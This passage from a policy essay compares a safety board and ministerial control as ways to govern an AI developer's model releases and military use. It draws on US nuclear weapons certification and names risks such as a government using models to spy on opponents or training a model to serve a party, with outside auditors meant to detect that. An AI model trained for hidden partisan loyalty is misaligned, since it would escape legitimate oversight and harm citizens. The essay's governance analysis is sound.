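| Releases | The safety board must approve | The minister decides after publishing the safety board's advice |
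| Orders | In writing, and only to delay a release | In writing, on any lawful matter |
| Military use | The safety board must approve the model | Ministers decide, within limits set by law |
| Amendment | Two-thirds, with opposition support | An ordinary law |

American law already handles nuclear weapons in a similar way. Every year the directors of three national laboratories assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable. Their reports must reach the president and Congress unaltered, though the president can ignore the advice.

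Under the charter for direct control, the minister could order the April release on the first of the month. The safety board's warning would appear the same day, and voters could consider both in May. Most of the attacks on computer networks would come after the vote, so voters would often not punish a government that chose to take the risk. But if the safety staff were being too cautious, the minister's order would get the model to patients three months sooner.

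Direct control also assumes that voters can remove the government at the next election. A government could make that impossible by using the developer's models to spy on opponents or command weapons loyal to it. Anyone who wants elected leaders in charge therefore has good reason to prevent those leaders from changing two of the draft's rules. The first bans training a model to serve a person or party and requires auditors from outside the government to check for such training. The second bars ministers from keeping a model for themselves while they delay its release to everyone else.
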